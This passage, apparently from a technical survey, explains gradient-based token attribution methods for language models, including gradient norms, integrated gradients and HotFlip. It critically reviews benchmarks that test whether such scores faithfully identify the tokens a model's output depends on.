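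The length of the embedding can also serve as a score by itself. Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, use no gradients. They feed each token's own final-layer vector to the part of the model that makes the prediction, read off the logit for the predicted label, and multiply it by the length of the token's embedding:

$$\|x_t\|_2 \times \text{logit}(\text{final vector of token } t)$$

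They include the length because earlier work had found that rarer and more informative words have longer embeddings, and because attention adds up transformed token vectors, so longer vectors should contribute more. The second reason is rather weak for models such as LLaMA, which rescale every vector to a standard size before each attention block.

Unlike the other scores, the length of the embedding depends on neither the context nor the target. "Dallas" would have the same length in a prompt about capitals as in one about football, so only the logit can indicate that it matters more to one than to the other. Abbasi and colleagues also ranked tokens by embedding length alone, removed the highest-ranked ones and measured the loss of confidence. With LLaMA 2, this ranking did better than every gradient score on film reviews but slightly worse than a random ranking on a question-answering dataset.

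### Swapping one real token for another

A token swap moves an embedding from $e$ to $e'$. If the slope at $e$ held for the whole distance, the first-order formula for small moves would give the effect of the swap:

$$F(e') - F(e) \approx (e' - e)\cdot g$$

Suppose the toy model's vocabulary has tokens at $(1.8, -0.6)$ and $(1.6, 0.8)$, both at distance 1 from token one's embedding, $(1, 0)$. Replacing token one with the first changes the target by $0.8 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 4 = 0$, so $F$ stays at 7. Using the second instead raises $F$ by $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$, to 12.

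Token one's gradient norm is 5 either way. In this linear model, that is the most any swap at distance 1 could add to the target, by the worst-case argument for small moves. The norm doesn't measure whether the vocabulary has a token in the required direction, which depends on the embedding table. If $(1.8, -0.6)$ were the only alternative, token one would still have the highest gradient norm in the text, but swapping it would leave the target unchanged.

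*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to find edits that fool text classifiers. It represented each symbol as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the symbol's place in the alphabet or vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The derivative of the loss with respect to the entry for symbol $b$ equals $e_b \cdot g$. Subtracting the derivative for the current symbol $a$ gives $(e_b - e_a)\cdot g$, the estimated change in the loss from replacing $a$ with $b$.

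A ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allow about a million single-token swaps. Measuring the effect of each swap exactly would take a separate run, but one forward and one backward pass give estimates for all of them. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) uses HotFlip to illustrate how closely adversarial attacks are related to explanations of which inputs matter.

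Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly edited single characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about the South African township of Soweto changed a news classifier's prediction from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). For more than 90% of the articles they attacked, a search using gradient-based estimates made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence. The search recomputes the gradient after every edit because the old gradient may no longer apply to the edited text.

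Changing a classifier's verdict proved much harder with whole words than with characters. The replacement had to have a similar embedding (a cosine above 0.8) and be the same part of speech, and common function words were excluded. Under these rules, Ebrahimi and colleagues could change the verdict on only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had got right. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" made a very negative review come out as positive. The contrast between characters and words may have as much to do with the rules as with the classifiers, but it shows that even someone with full access to the gradients may have few real edits available.

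### Where the estimate goes wrong

The swap estimate is exact for a linear target but inaccurate when the gradient changes between the two tokens. For example, if $F = u_1^2$ and the current token has $u_1 = 1$, the gradient is 2. For a swap to a token with $u_1 = 2$, the estimate is 2 and the true change is 3. For a swap to $u_1 = 3$, the estimate is 4 and the true change is 8. Doubling the distance here quadruples the error, from 1 to 4.

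This change of slope is called curvature. The Hessian, the table of second derivatives, describes it for every pair of numbers in the input, including pairs that belong to different tokens. If the toy model's middle term is again $4u_2v_2$, token one's gradient is $(3, 8)$. Swapping token one to $(1.6, 0.8)$ raises $F$ by 8.2, and swapping token two from $(0, 2)$ to $(0, 1)$ lowers it by 2. The gradient estimates for these separate swaps are exact, and they add up to a rise of 6.2. But making both swaps raises $F$ by only 3, because $u_2$ is now multiplied by 4 instead of 8.

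*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* gives an exact expression for such errors. Mask some of the tokens, and let $\Delta X$ be the combined change in their embeddings when they are restored. Multiplying the gradient at the masked input by $\Delta X$ gives a prediction of how much the log-probability of the next token will rise. The prediction misses by exactly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left|\Delta X^\top H(\xi)\,\Delta X\right|$$

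where $H(\xi)$ is the Hessian at some point $\xi$ between the masked and the full input. The same holds, with a different intermediate point, if the gradient comes from the full input. This is Taylor's theorem applied to masked tokens, so it is sound for any model smooth enough to have second derivatives. It applies to gradient × input and to swap estimates. A gradient norm doesn't predict the effect of any particular change, so the formula does not describe an error in it.

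The paper also claims that the error is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu\|\Delta X\|_2^2$ if every eigenvalue of the Hessian (the curvature along one of its principal directions) has a magnitude of at least $\mu$. This bound can fail when some directions curve upwards and others downwards, so curvature makes large errors possible but does not guarantee them. With curvatures of 1 and −1 and a move of $(1, 1)$, the claimed minimum is 1, but the two effects cancel and the actual error is 0. In a remark after the proof, the paper concedes that errors may be small in "sign-cancelling directions", which contradicts the stated bound.

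### Saturation

Curvature has its starkest effect when two tokens each suffice for the same result. Suppose a film review gives a rating of "7 out of 10" twice, and either mention is enough for a classifier to call the review positive. A simple model of this is

$$F = \min(1, a + b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the first or second mention is present and 0 if it is absent. With both present, $a + b$ is 2 and $F$ is stuck at its ceiling of 1, so both gradients are zero. The gradient norm, gradient × input and both versions of normgrad are then zero too. Removing either mention leaves $F$ at 1, so ablating them one at a time also gives zeros. Removing both lowers $F$ to 0. The ratings fully account for the verdict, yet each gets a score of zero.

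Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network with this behaviour to argue against both gradients and one-at-a-time ablation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned the objection into a rule. If an input differs from a neutral baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature should get a non-zero score. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from the baseline $X'$, moves in a straight line to the actual input $X$, and averages the gradients along the way:

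$$\text{IG}_t = (x_t - x'_t)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t}\big(X' + \alpha(X - X')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the rating example, the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Both gradients are 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, where $a + b$ reaches 1, and 0 after that. Each gradient averages 0.5 along the path, so each mention gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the full input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it always holds, apart from numerical error. In practice, they approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

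A zero gradient is still correct if a reader wants to know whether editing the first rating would change the verdict, because it would not. Integrated gradients instead assign each word a share of the difference between the model's output for this review and its output for a blank one.

The toy model shows how the scores differ when the target is linear. The integrated gradients and ablation scores in the table use zero embeddings as the reference.

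| Score | Formula | Token one | Token two | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | $\lVert g_t\rVert_2$ | 5 | 2 | How much could a small change to the embedding change the target? |
| Gradient × input | $g_t\cdot x_t$ | 3 | 4 | Roughly how much would the target fall if the embedding became zero? |
| Length of elementwise product | $\lVert g_t\odot x_t\rVert_2$ | 3 | 4 | How much could small percentage changes to the embedding's numbers change the target? |
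| NormGrad | $\lVert g_t\rVert_2\lVert x_t\rVert_2$ | 5 | 4 | How much would this position contribute to changing shared weights in a training step? |
| Integrated gradients | average gradient · $(x_t - x'_t)$ | 3 | 4 | What is the token's share of the difference from the baseline? |
| Ablation | $F(X) - F(X \text{ with } x_t = 0)$ | 3 | 4 | How much does the target fall when this token alone is blank? |
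| Embedding length | $\lVert x_t\rVert_2$ | 1 | 2 | How long is the embedding, in any context? |

Integrated gradients depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest zero embeddings for text and advise checking that the model's output for the baseline is close to zero. But a language model given only zero embeddings still assigns probabilities to every possible next token, so the scores for "Austin" add up to the difference between the model's output for "Austin" on the real prompt and its output for "Austin" on that meaningless input.

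The scores also depend on the path. A path that introduced the first rating before the second would give the first all the credit and the second none, and the scores would still add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. But they also mention a method from economics that averages over every order of introducing the inputs, which can give different scores. If a function returns the smaller of two numbers and the inputs are 1 and 3, the straight path from zero gives all the credit to the 1, whereas averaging over both orders gives each number half. They call the choice "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes a similar point about later proofs that derive integrated gradients from particular sets of axioms. Several sets lead to the same straight-line method, which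 strengthens the case for it, but every proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

*HETA* gives an example in which integrated gradients are zero too. Let $F$ be $x_1 + x_2 - 2$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise, with both inputs at 0 and a baseline of $(-1, -1)$. $F$ is flat along the whole path, so both scores are zero, although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would raise $F$ to 0.1. The paper counts this as a failure, but the zeros seem correct for what integrated gradients measure. The method divides the difference in $F$ between the baseline and the input, and here that difference is 0. The example does show that a zero score doesn't prove that a token can't matter.

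### Self-repair in attention

The softmax inside an attention head can produce a similar cancellation. The head gets its weights by applying softmax to a raw attention score for each position. Edin and colleagues consider three positions with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, whose vectors contribute the values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Removing the first position's score shifts its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing the first two scores shifts all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

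The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Write $w_j$ for the weight of position $j$ and $c_j$ for how much its value would add to the target per unit of weight. Simplified, the derivative of the target with respect to the attention score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j} = w_j\left(c_j - \sum_k w_k c_k\right)$$

The bracket is the difference between the position's own value and the weighted average over all positions. Both are 1 for the first two positions, so the derivative is 0.5 × 0 = 0. At the third position the derivative is also zero, because the weight is zero. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, after a more general tendency of networks to make up for the loss of a part.

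They looked for the effect in seven models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families. In attention heads where several positions mattered, they removed the two largest attention scores separately and then together, and the joint effect tended to exceed the sum of the separate ones. They calculated the effects only within the attention layer, to keep other components from compensating. The results are good evidence that the cancellation happens inside attention, but they don't measure how much it distorts the score of a whole token.

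A token's gradient norm can be nonzero even when the attention scores' gradients are zero, because the token's embedding also affects the value that the head copies. In the example, the derivative through that value is still 0.5 for each of the first two positions. The gradient leaves out the token's influence on where the head attends, so a token that matters mainly by directing attention is the most likely to get too low an attribution score.

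*GIM* addresses this by recomputing the weights with a softer softmax, dividing the attention scores by 2, during the backward pass only. This turns weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 into about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, so the third position's different value counts for more and the terms cancel less completely. The forward pass is unchanged, so the model's answer stays the same. Edin and colleagues combine this with two other modifications. They acknowledge that they cannot attribute the improvement in their test scores to fixing this particular problem, and the softer softmax sometimes made the scores worse for the smaller of their two Qwen models.

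One justification for boosting the gradient is an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him. Holding back one shot would not have saved him, but both soldiers are responsible. The analogy is persuasive for assigning credit for the output. But the boosted gradient is less accurate than the ordinary one for predicting what changing one token would do, because it indicates an effect that would not occur.

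### Changing the prediction without changing the words

All these difficulties concern how far swapping one real token for another moves an embedding, compared with the distance over which the gradient is reliable. An informal experiment in *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings* (Pena, 2025) gives a rough idea of these distances. Pena gave ModernBERT-large, a fill-in-the-blank model, the prompt "The animal that says bark is a ____" and a second prompt with "neigh" in place of "bark". Pena then took the gradient of the cross-entropy between the two predictions, which measures how poorly the model's answer to the first prompt matches its answer to the second. This gradient indicates how each embedding in the "bark" prompt would have to move to produce the "neigh" answer.

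Pena lists the tokens with the three largest gradient norms as "says", "dog" and "animal", and finds this encouraging, but "dog" does not occur in the prompt. Pena may have meant "bark", which would be a sensible result, but the list as written is not evidence that the score identifies the word that matters.

Pena also searched the vocabulary for the token whose embedding best matched each gradient's direction, but found nothing that resembled "neigh". Pena describes the gradient as pointing towards a better match between the predictions, whereas the gradient that standard software returns points towards a worse one. Unless Pena reversed it, Pena was looking for the wrong tokens.

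The gradients were also nearly perpendicular to the tokens' own embeddings, with cosines of about −0.01, probably because ModernBERT rescales each embedding to a standard size immediately after looking it up. Changing an embedding's length therefore has almost no effect on the output, so the gradient has almost no component along the embedding. In such a model, gradient × input would be close to zero for every token, whatever the tokens contributed. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline would also be awkward to compute, because nearly all the change in the output would happen very close to the baseline.

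Pena then adjusted the embeddings with a standard optimization algorithm to reduce the mismatch. The prediction soon became almost identical to the one for "neigh". After 500 steps, the embedding of "bark" had moved about 0.8 from its starting point, which was about 2.5 from "neigh". It had moved more towards "neigh" than towards any other token, but only loosely in that direction (a cosine of about 0.3), so it was still about 2.4 away. Even after 10,000 steps, the closest token in the vocabulary to the moved embedding was still the original "bark".

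The model therefore gave practically the same answer for the word "neigh" and for slightly altered embeddings whose nearest tokens still formed the original sentence. Over 64 examples, the mismatch again approached zero while the embeddings stopped moving after a short distance, and "bark" was unusual in moving toward a meaningful word at all. When Pena started from random embeddings instead of real words, the optimization succeeded just as reliably, and no embedding's nearest token changed.

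Pena ran one version of the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, with much the same result. Starting from 64 sequences of random embeddings, the optimization brought the prediction very close to the one for "neigh" in fewer than 1,000 steps, and nearly every number in the embeddings changed by less than 0.02. This time some of the nearest tokens changed, but into nonsense. Pena suggests that points giving any desired prediction lie close to almost every starting point, because the embeddings can move in so many directions.

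That explanation is a conjecture, and optimizing all the embeddings at once is a more powerful intervention than moving one. But the optimization succeeded easily, which suggests that much of what a gradient norm measures is sensitivity to changes that no edit to the text could produce. For the swap from "bark" to "neigh", the relevant slope is the one toward "neigh", and even that may change over a distance of 2.5.

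## Tests of whether the scores are faithful

Researchers have tested in several ways whether gradient norms and other attribution methods give high scores to the tokens that matter in real text. No test can compare the scores with the right answer, because nobody knows in advance how much an output depends on each token. Each test therefore needs a substitute for the right answer, and its results are only as reliable as that substitute.

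### Deleting the top-ranked tokens

The most common test ranks the tokens by score, blanks the highest-ranked ones and measures how far the target falls. If the ranking is good, the target should fall further than it does when random tokens are blanked. The test assumes that blanking a token removes its information and has no other effect.

Liu and colleagues ran this test on six models with 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA consists of story passages whose last word people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. IWSLT2017 consists of German text from TED talks followed by an English translation, and the model has to predict the translation's last word. Liu and colleagues set the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero. Let $d_5$, $d_{10}$ and $d_{20}$ be the resulting changes in the log-probability of the correct word. The area over the perturbation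 curve, or AOPC, joins these three points with straight lines and takes the area:

$$\text{AOPC} = \tfrac{0.05}{2}(d_5+d_{10}) + \tfrac{0.10}{2}(d_{10}+d_{20})$$

A more negative figure means a larger fall, and so a better ranking. The two widths add up to 0.15, so by this formula an AOPC of −1.30 means the log-probability falls by about 8.7 on average, making the word nearly 6,000 times less likely. But Liu and colleagues also describe their figures as averages, and if they are, −1.30 means the word becomes only about 3.7 times less likely. Comparisons between methods come out the same either way.

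| Model | Dataset | Random | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Gradient norm of the logit | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | LAMBADA | −0.26 | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | IWSLT2017 | −0.30 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.09 | −1.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | LAMBADA | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | IWSLT2017 | −0.19 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
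| Qwen2.5 1.5B | LAMBADA | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 | −1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | IWSLT2017 | −0.25 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.24 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | IWSLT2017 | −0.20 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B | LAMBADA | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B | IWSLT2017 | −0.41 | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −1.29 | −1.39 |
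| Gemma-3 4B | LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B | IWSLT2017 | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

Every gradient method does much better than chance in nearly every row, and most of the differences among them are small. The plain gradient norm beats both older methods in half of the rows. It loses to at least one of them in all four Qwen rows and both Gemma translation rows, most clearly on Gemma-3 4B, where it scores −1.06 against −1.34 for integrated gradients. The benchmark computes "gradient × input" as the length of the elementwise product, so it does not cover the signed dot product that the name usually refers to.

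Fisher Scope beats the plain norm in every row, though by 0.02 or less on the LLaMA models. This is surprising because the test measures the fall in one word's probability, and Fisher Scope doesn't use that word to compute its scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones that likely predictions depend on most. This is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test it separately.

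The paper's main claim is that the new variants significantly outperform the best older method in 10 of the 12 settings, by about 0.03 to 0.16. The comparison slightly favors the new variants, because the researchers picked the best of three Scopes and the better of two older methods for each setting, using the same results they then tested. Of the other two settings, one was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better in the other by about 0.15.

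### Text unlike anything in training

Liu and colleagues repeated the benchmark with a padding token in place of the zeros. The methods ranked in much the same order on LLaMA and Qwen, but not on Gemma. On Gemma-3 1B with LAMBADA, the plain norm had scored better than integrated gradients with zeros (−1.64 against −0.69), but the two were nearly equal with padding (−0.80 and −0.81). On Gemma-3 4B with the translations, Temperature Scope moved from last among the gradient methods to first.

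Liu and colleagues call their conclusion robust because one of their variants was best or tied for best in every setting. But the Gemma results show that a method's rank can depend on which filler replaces the tokens. A researcher's later choice of filler can't change how much the model relied on a token in the original passage, so the test must partly measure the model's reaction to the filler.

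Language models learn from mostly fluent text and have rarely, if ever, seen a passage with a fifth of its embeddings set to zero. Such inputs are out of distribution (unlike the training data), so a model's behaviour on them may reveal little about how it handles ordinary text. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that rated "The beautiful images and solemn words" 99.1% positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", which integrated gradients had ranked highest, lowered this to 71.7%. Masking "The" as well raised it to 86.0%, and masking "and" raised it to 94.8%, with only "words" left. The top-ranked words were sensible choices, but a test that masks tokens until the classification changes would give the ranking the lowest possible score, because the classification stayed positive.

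Crothers and colleagues also compared two classifiers of toxic comments, one built on BERT and the other on a similar model, RoBERTa. The classifiers were about equally accurate (F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7). Masking tokens one by one never changed the BERT model's classification on 9% of the comments, compared with 86% for the RoBERTa model. About 91% of the comments in the dataset were inoffensive, and deleting words from an inoffensive comment rarely makes it toxic. A model is arguably right to keep its classification in such cases, but the test counts this against the explanation.

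Crothers and colleagues conclude that masking tests can compare different explanations of the same model but cannot show that one model is more interpretable than another. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues therefore gives no reason to think gradient norms are more faithful for Gemma-3 4B than for LLaMA-3.2 3B, even though the AOPC on LAMBADA is −1.78 for Gemma and −1.16 for LLaMA.

Comparisons between attribution methods can also be uneven within one model. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* measured how often erasing or replacing tokens in film reviews made the text abnormal for an instruction-tuned Gemma-2b. A text counted as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original reviews. Erasing the tokens with the highest gradient norms made 20% of the texts abnormal. Erasing those ranked highest by KernelSHAP, which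 fits a linear model to many partly masked copies of the text, made 81% abnormal, so the same deletion procedure tested the two methods on very different kinds of input. Replacing tokens with an "unknown" marker made at least 97% of the texts abnormal, whichever of three methods chose the tokens.

Almost none of the damaged texts were abnormal for a second version of Gemma-2b, which was fine-tuned to classify these reviews. The paper takes this as a sign that fine-tuned models tolerate damage. That may be too optimistic, since the classifiers that Crothers and colleagues studied were also fine-tuned. A model may assign a damaged text an ordinary probability and still classify it erratically.

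### Rewriting the text instead of deleting from it

The same paper proposes a test that keeps the text fluent. An attribution method ranks the tokens, and a second language model, the editor, replaces the top 10% with new text meant to change the classifier's verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the editor replaces the top 20%, and so on up to 50%. The fewer tokens the editor has to replace to change the verdict, the better the ranking. When editors made the replacements, only about 1% to 11% of the rewritten texts appeared to be abnormal inputs for the instruction-following model.

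The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked over 200 texts per dataset, with Pythia-1.4B as the editor. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and AG-News contains news stories in four categories. Texts whose classification never changed count as 50%.

| Score | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | AG-News, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruct | IMDB, instruct | AG-News, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
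| Gradient norm (L2) | 33.4 | 31.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 42.3 | 46.6 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Ablation | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

For the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm does best on both sets of film reviews, ahead of ablation. Its advantage over a random baseline shrinks to about three points for the instruction-following model and disappears on news stories. This is discouraging, because the instruction-following model is closer to the ones most people use. Integrated gradients do little better than chance, but the paper averaged only five gradients per text, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend at least 20.

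This test may suit the gradient norm better than deletion does, because the editor looks for the most damaging replacement and the norm measures the most damaging small change. Deletion measures a token's contribution, meaning what the output loses without it. But using an editor also weakens the test, because a good writer can turn a favourable review into a hostile one by rewriting almost any third of it. The paper adds that an editor may flip the verdict by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier that has little to do with the replaced tokens.

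### Soft deletion and Grad-ELLM

A different remedy is to let chance decide which tokens to remove. In a pair of measures by Zhao and Shan, each token's embedding survives with a probability equal to its attribution score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise becomes zero. Let $D$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the original text and for the thinned text, and let $D_0$ be the same distance when every embedding is zero. The sufficiency measure, Soft-NS, is

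$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D)}{D_0}$$

The sufficiency measure is 1 if the surviving tokens are enough to reproduce the original output. The comprehensiveness measure, Soft-NC, instead removes each token with probability equal to its score. Its value is $D/D_0$, so a larger value means the removed tokens mattered more.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in this design. A method whose scores are high on average keeps more of the text, which brings the model's output closer to the original. On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while plain gradients kept 21. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, compared with 0.087 for plain gradients, and beat every established method in the comparison, so Soft-NS is clearly measuring something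 other than faithfulness.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed value $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average about 0.37. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average about 0.53. Their order stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

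They introduce a new attribution method, Grad-ELLM, in the same paper. It scores each position $i$ from the value vector $v_i$ that an attention block copies from there:

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

where $w_c$ is the derivative of the target logit with respect to component $c$ of the block's output, and $\lambda_i$ is a softened attention weight. This resembles gradient × input, with the value vectors in place of the embeddings. The method adds up the scores from one or more layers. In later layers, the vector at a position already carries information from earlier tokens, so a high score for a position is not strictly a score for the token that stands there.

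Grad-ELLM has the best average on the corrected comprehensiveness measure for both main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but the evidence that it is better is weak. For one of the models, the lead comes entirely from one question-answering dataset. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.550 and raw attention weights average 0.567. Huang and Chan also picked the number of layers that did best on the corrected measures for each combination of dataset and model, an advantage the other methods did not have.

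Plain gradients had mixed results on the corrected test. On sufficiency, they clearly beat random scores for both models (0.500 against 0.427, and 0.467 against 0.365). On comprehensiveness, they beat random scores for one model (0.878 against 0.779) but were slightly worse for the other (0.490 against 0.499). For the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, they beat random scores by 0.603 to 0.510 on sufficiency, but only by 0.385 to 0.377 on comprehensiveness. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need context to do the task at all or because the methods rank the top tokens in the wrong order.

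Two older tests in the same paper give conflicting results for the same scores. One deletes tokens from the top of the ranking and records how often the model's prediction changes. The other starts with no tokens and adds them back in ranked order. For Mistral-7B, plain gradients ranked first when tokens were added but behind five other methods when tokens were deleted.

Huang and Chan also ran a version of their test that freezes the attention weights at their values for the original text. Thinning the text can then change what the heads copy but not where they attend, whereas in the ordinary version it can change both. With frozen attention, plain gradients beat random scores on sufficiency by similar margins. But neither the correction nor the frozen attention addresses the zeros, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that the thinned inputs may still be unlike natural text.

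### Averaging over possible replacements

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a filler by considering every token in the vocabulary. If $p$ is the prompt and $r$ the model's response, the score of the token at position $t$ is

$$A_t = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v B(v)\, P(r \mid p \text{ with } v \text{ at position } t)}$$

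Here $B(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at that position given the rest of the prompt, which can be calculated from the model's output alone. Natural replacements therefore get a lot of weight and absurd ones almost none. A score of zero means that knowing the actual token makes the response no more likely, on balance, than leaving the position open. Calculating the scores requires a sum over the whole vocabulary for each prompt token.

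They compared this score with five others on six small models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B, using four measures. The first removes the top tokens, the second keeps only the top tokens, and the third is a normalized version of AOPC. The fourth, infidelity, changes the input at random and squares the difference between the actual change in the output and the change the scores predict. The new score was better than the others or close to them in most cases.

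Seven prompts are far too few to settle a ranking of methods, and one has a false premise, asking what year Albert Einstein visited Mars. The comparison includes gradient × input but not the gradient norm. Infidelity would also be a poor test of the norm, because a score without a sign cannot predict whether an output will rise or fall. Shilpika and colleagues removed tokens by replacing them, and they note that deletion results depend on the removal method.

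### Planting a shortcut

The problem of damaged text largely disappears if a researcher decides in advance what the model should depend on. Bastings and colleagues did this with planted words such as "zeroa" and "onea". They tried three rules. The label was determined by a single planted word in one, by a planted word only when a second special word was also present in another, and by the order of two words in the third.

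The planted examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-word rules, Bastings and colleagues also put just one of the two words into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model would not treat every text with a strange word as a special case. The models learned all three rules almost perfectly, and their average accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most 0.6 points.

The main measure is precision, the share of the planted words that appear at the top of the ranking. If the rule involves two words, only the top two places count. The table shows the results on SST-2 for BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was common before transformers. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's predictions on 3,000 masked copies of the text.

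| Score | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

On BERT, the gradient norm found the two-word rules more reliably with a single backward pass than LIME did with thousands of runs. The norm's weakest result on BERT, for a two-word rule in the long IMDB reviews, was still better than LIME's. On the LSTM, the norm's precision for two-word rules was only about 0.5, which would result from finding one word and missing the other. In a dataset of toxic comments, a reader would have had to check an average of 13 tokens in the LSTM's ranking to find both words of an ordered pair, compared with two in BERT's.

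Gradient × input shows the opposite pattern and works much better on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect that gradients are less noisy in BERT because its layers add to a running vector instead of replacing it. They didn't test that explanation, and all their results come from a single training run per model. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline did exactly as badly as gradient × input on BERT, and using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made no difference. A baseline of mask tokens helped, but the method still did far worse than the gradient norm.

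The gradient norm gets its best results on this test, which also has the most trustworthy right answer. But the test is easy, because one or two tokens determine the output and the other words have no effect, while few real outputs depend on so few tokens. Later work confirms that the norm does well on fine-tuned classifiers of film reviews, as it did for Gemma-2b in the test with rewritten text. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the norm is the best choice for transformers in general, given the results for Qwen and for instruction-following models.

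### Scores that should agree

In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021), Ding and Koehn tested whether scores stay the same when the model's reasoning should stay the same. In one test, they changed the nouns in a sentence but not their grammatical gender. "The nun bought the son a gift because" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because" should both lead the model to predict "she" for the same reason, so the scores for the two sentences should correlate. In the other test, they trained a smaller model to imitate the original and compared the two models' scores for the same sentence.

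For the 16-layer transformer, gradient × input gave correlations of about 0.37 and 0.55 on two sets of altered sentences. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over 30 copies of the input with random noise added, raised these to about 0.6 and 0.76. Gradient × input did worse in the comparison with a 4-layer imitation, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.29 across four datasets, while SmoothGrad's were between 0.57 and 0.69. On QRNN, a recurrent architecture, SmoothGrad did worse than gradient × input in the same comparison, with correlations as low as 0.01.

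Both tests rest on debatable assumptions. A 4-layer model that gives the same answers as a 16-layer one may well compute them differently, in which case different scores would be correct. Scores can also easily agree without being faithful. For example, a method that always ranked tokens by position, with the first token highest, would pass both tests perfectly.

Ding and Koehn tested the gradient norm only for plausibility, by checking its scores against grammar, and did not run these faithfulness tests on it. When a model continues "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" with a plural verb, the plural noun "companies" should outrank the singular nouns "U.S." and "Europe". On the transformer, the norm passed between 48% and 67% of the time, depending on the dataset, while guessing would pass about half the time. But the test requires scores that show whether a word pushes the model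 towards or away from the plural verb. The norm has no direction, so it can correctly give "Europe" a high score if that word pushes the model strongly towards a singular verb. Ding and Koehn dropped the norm partly for this reason.

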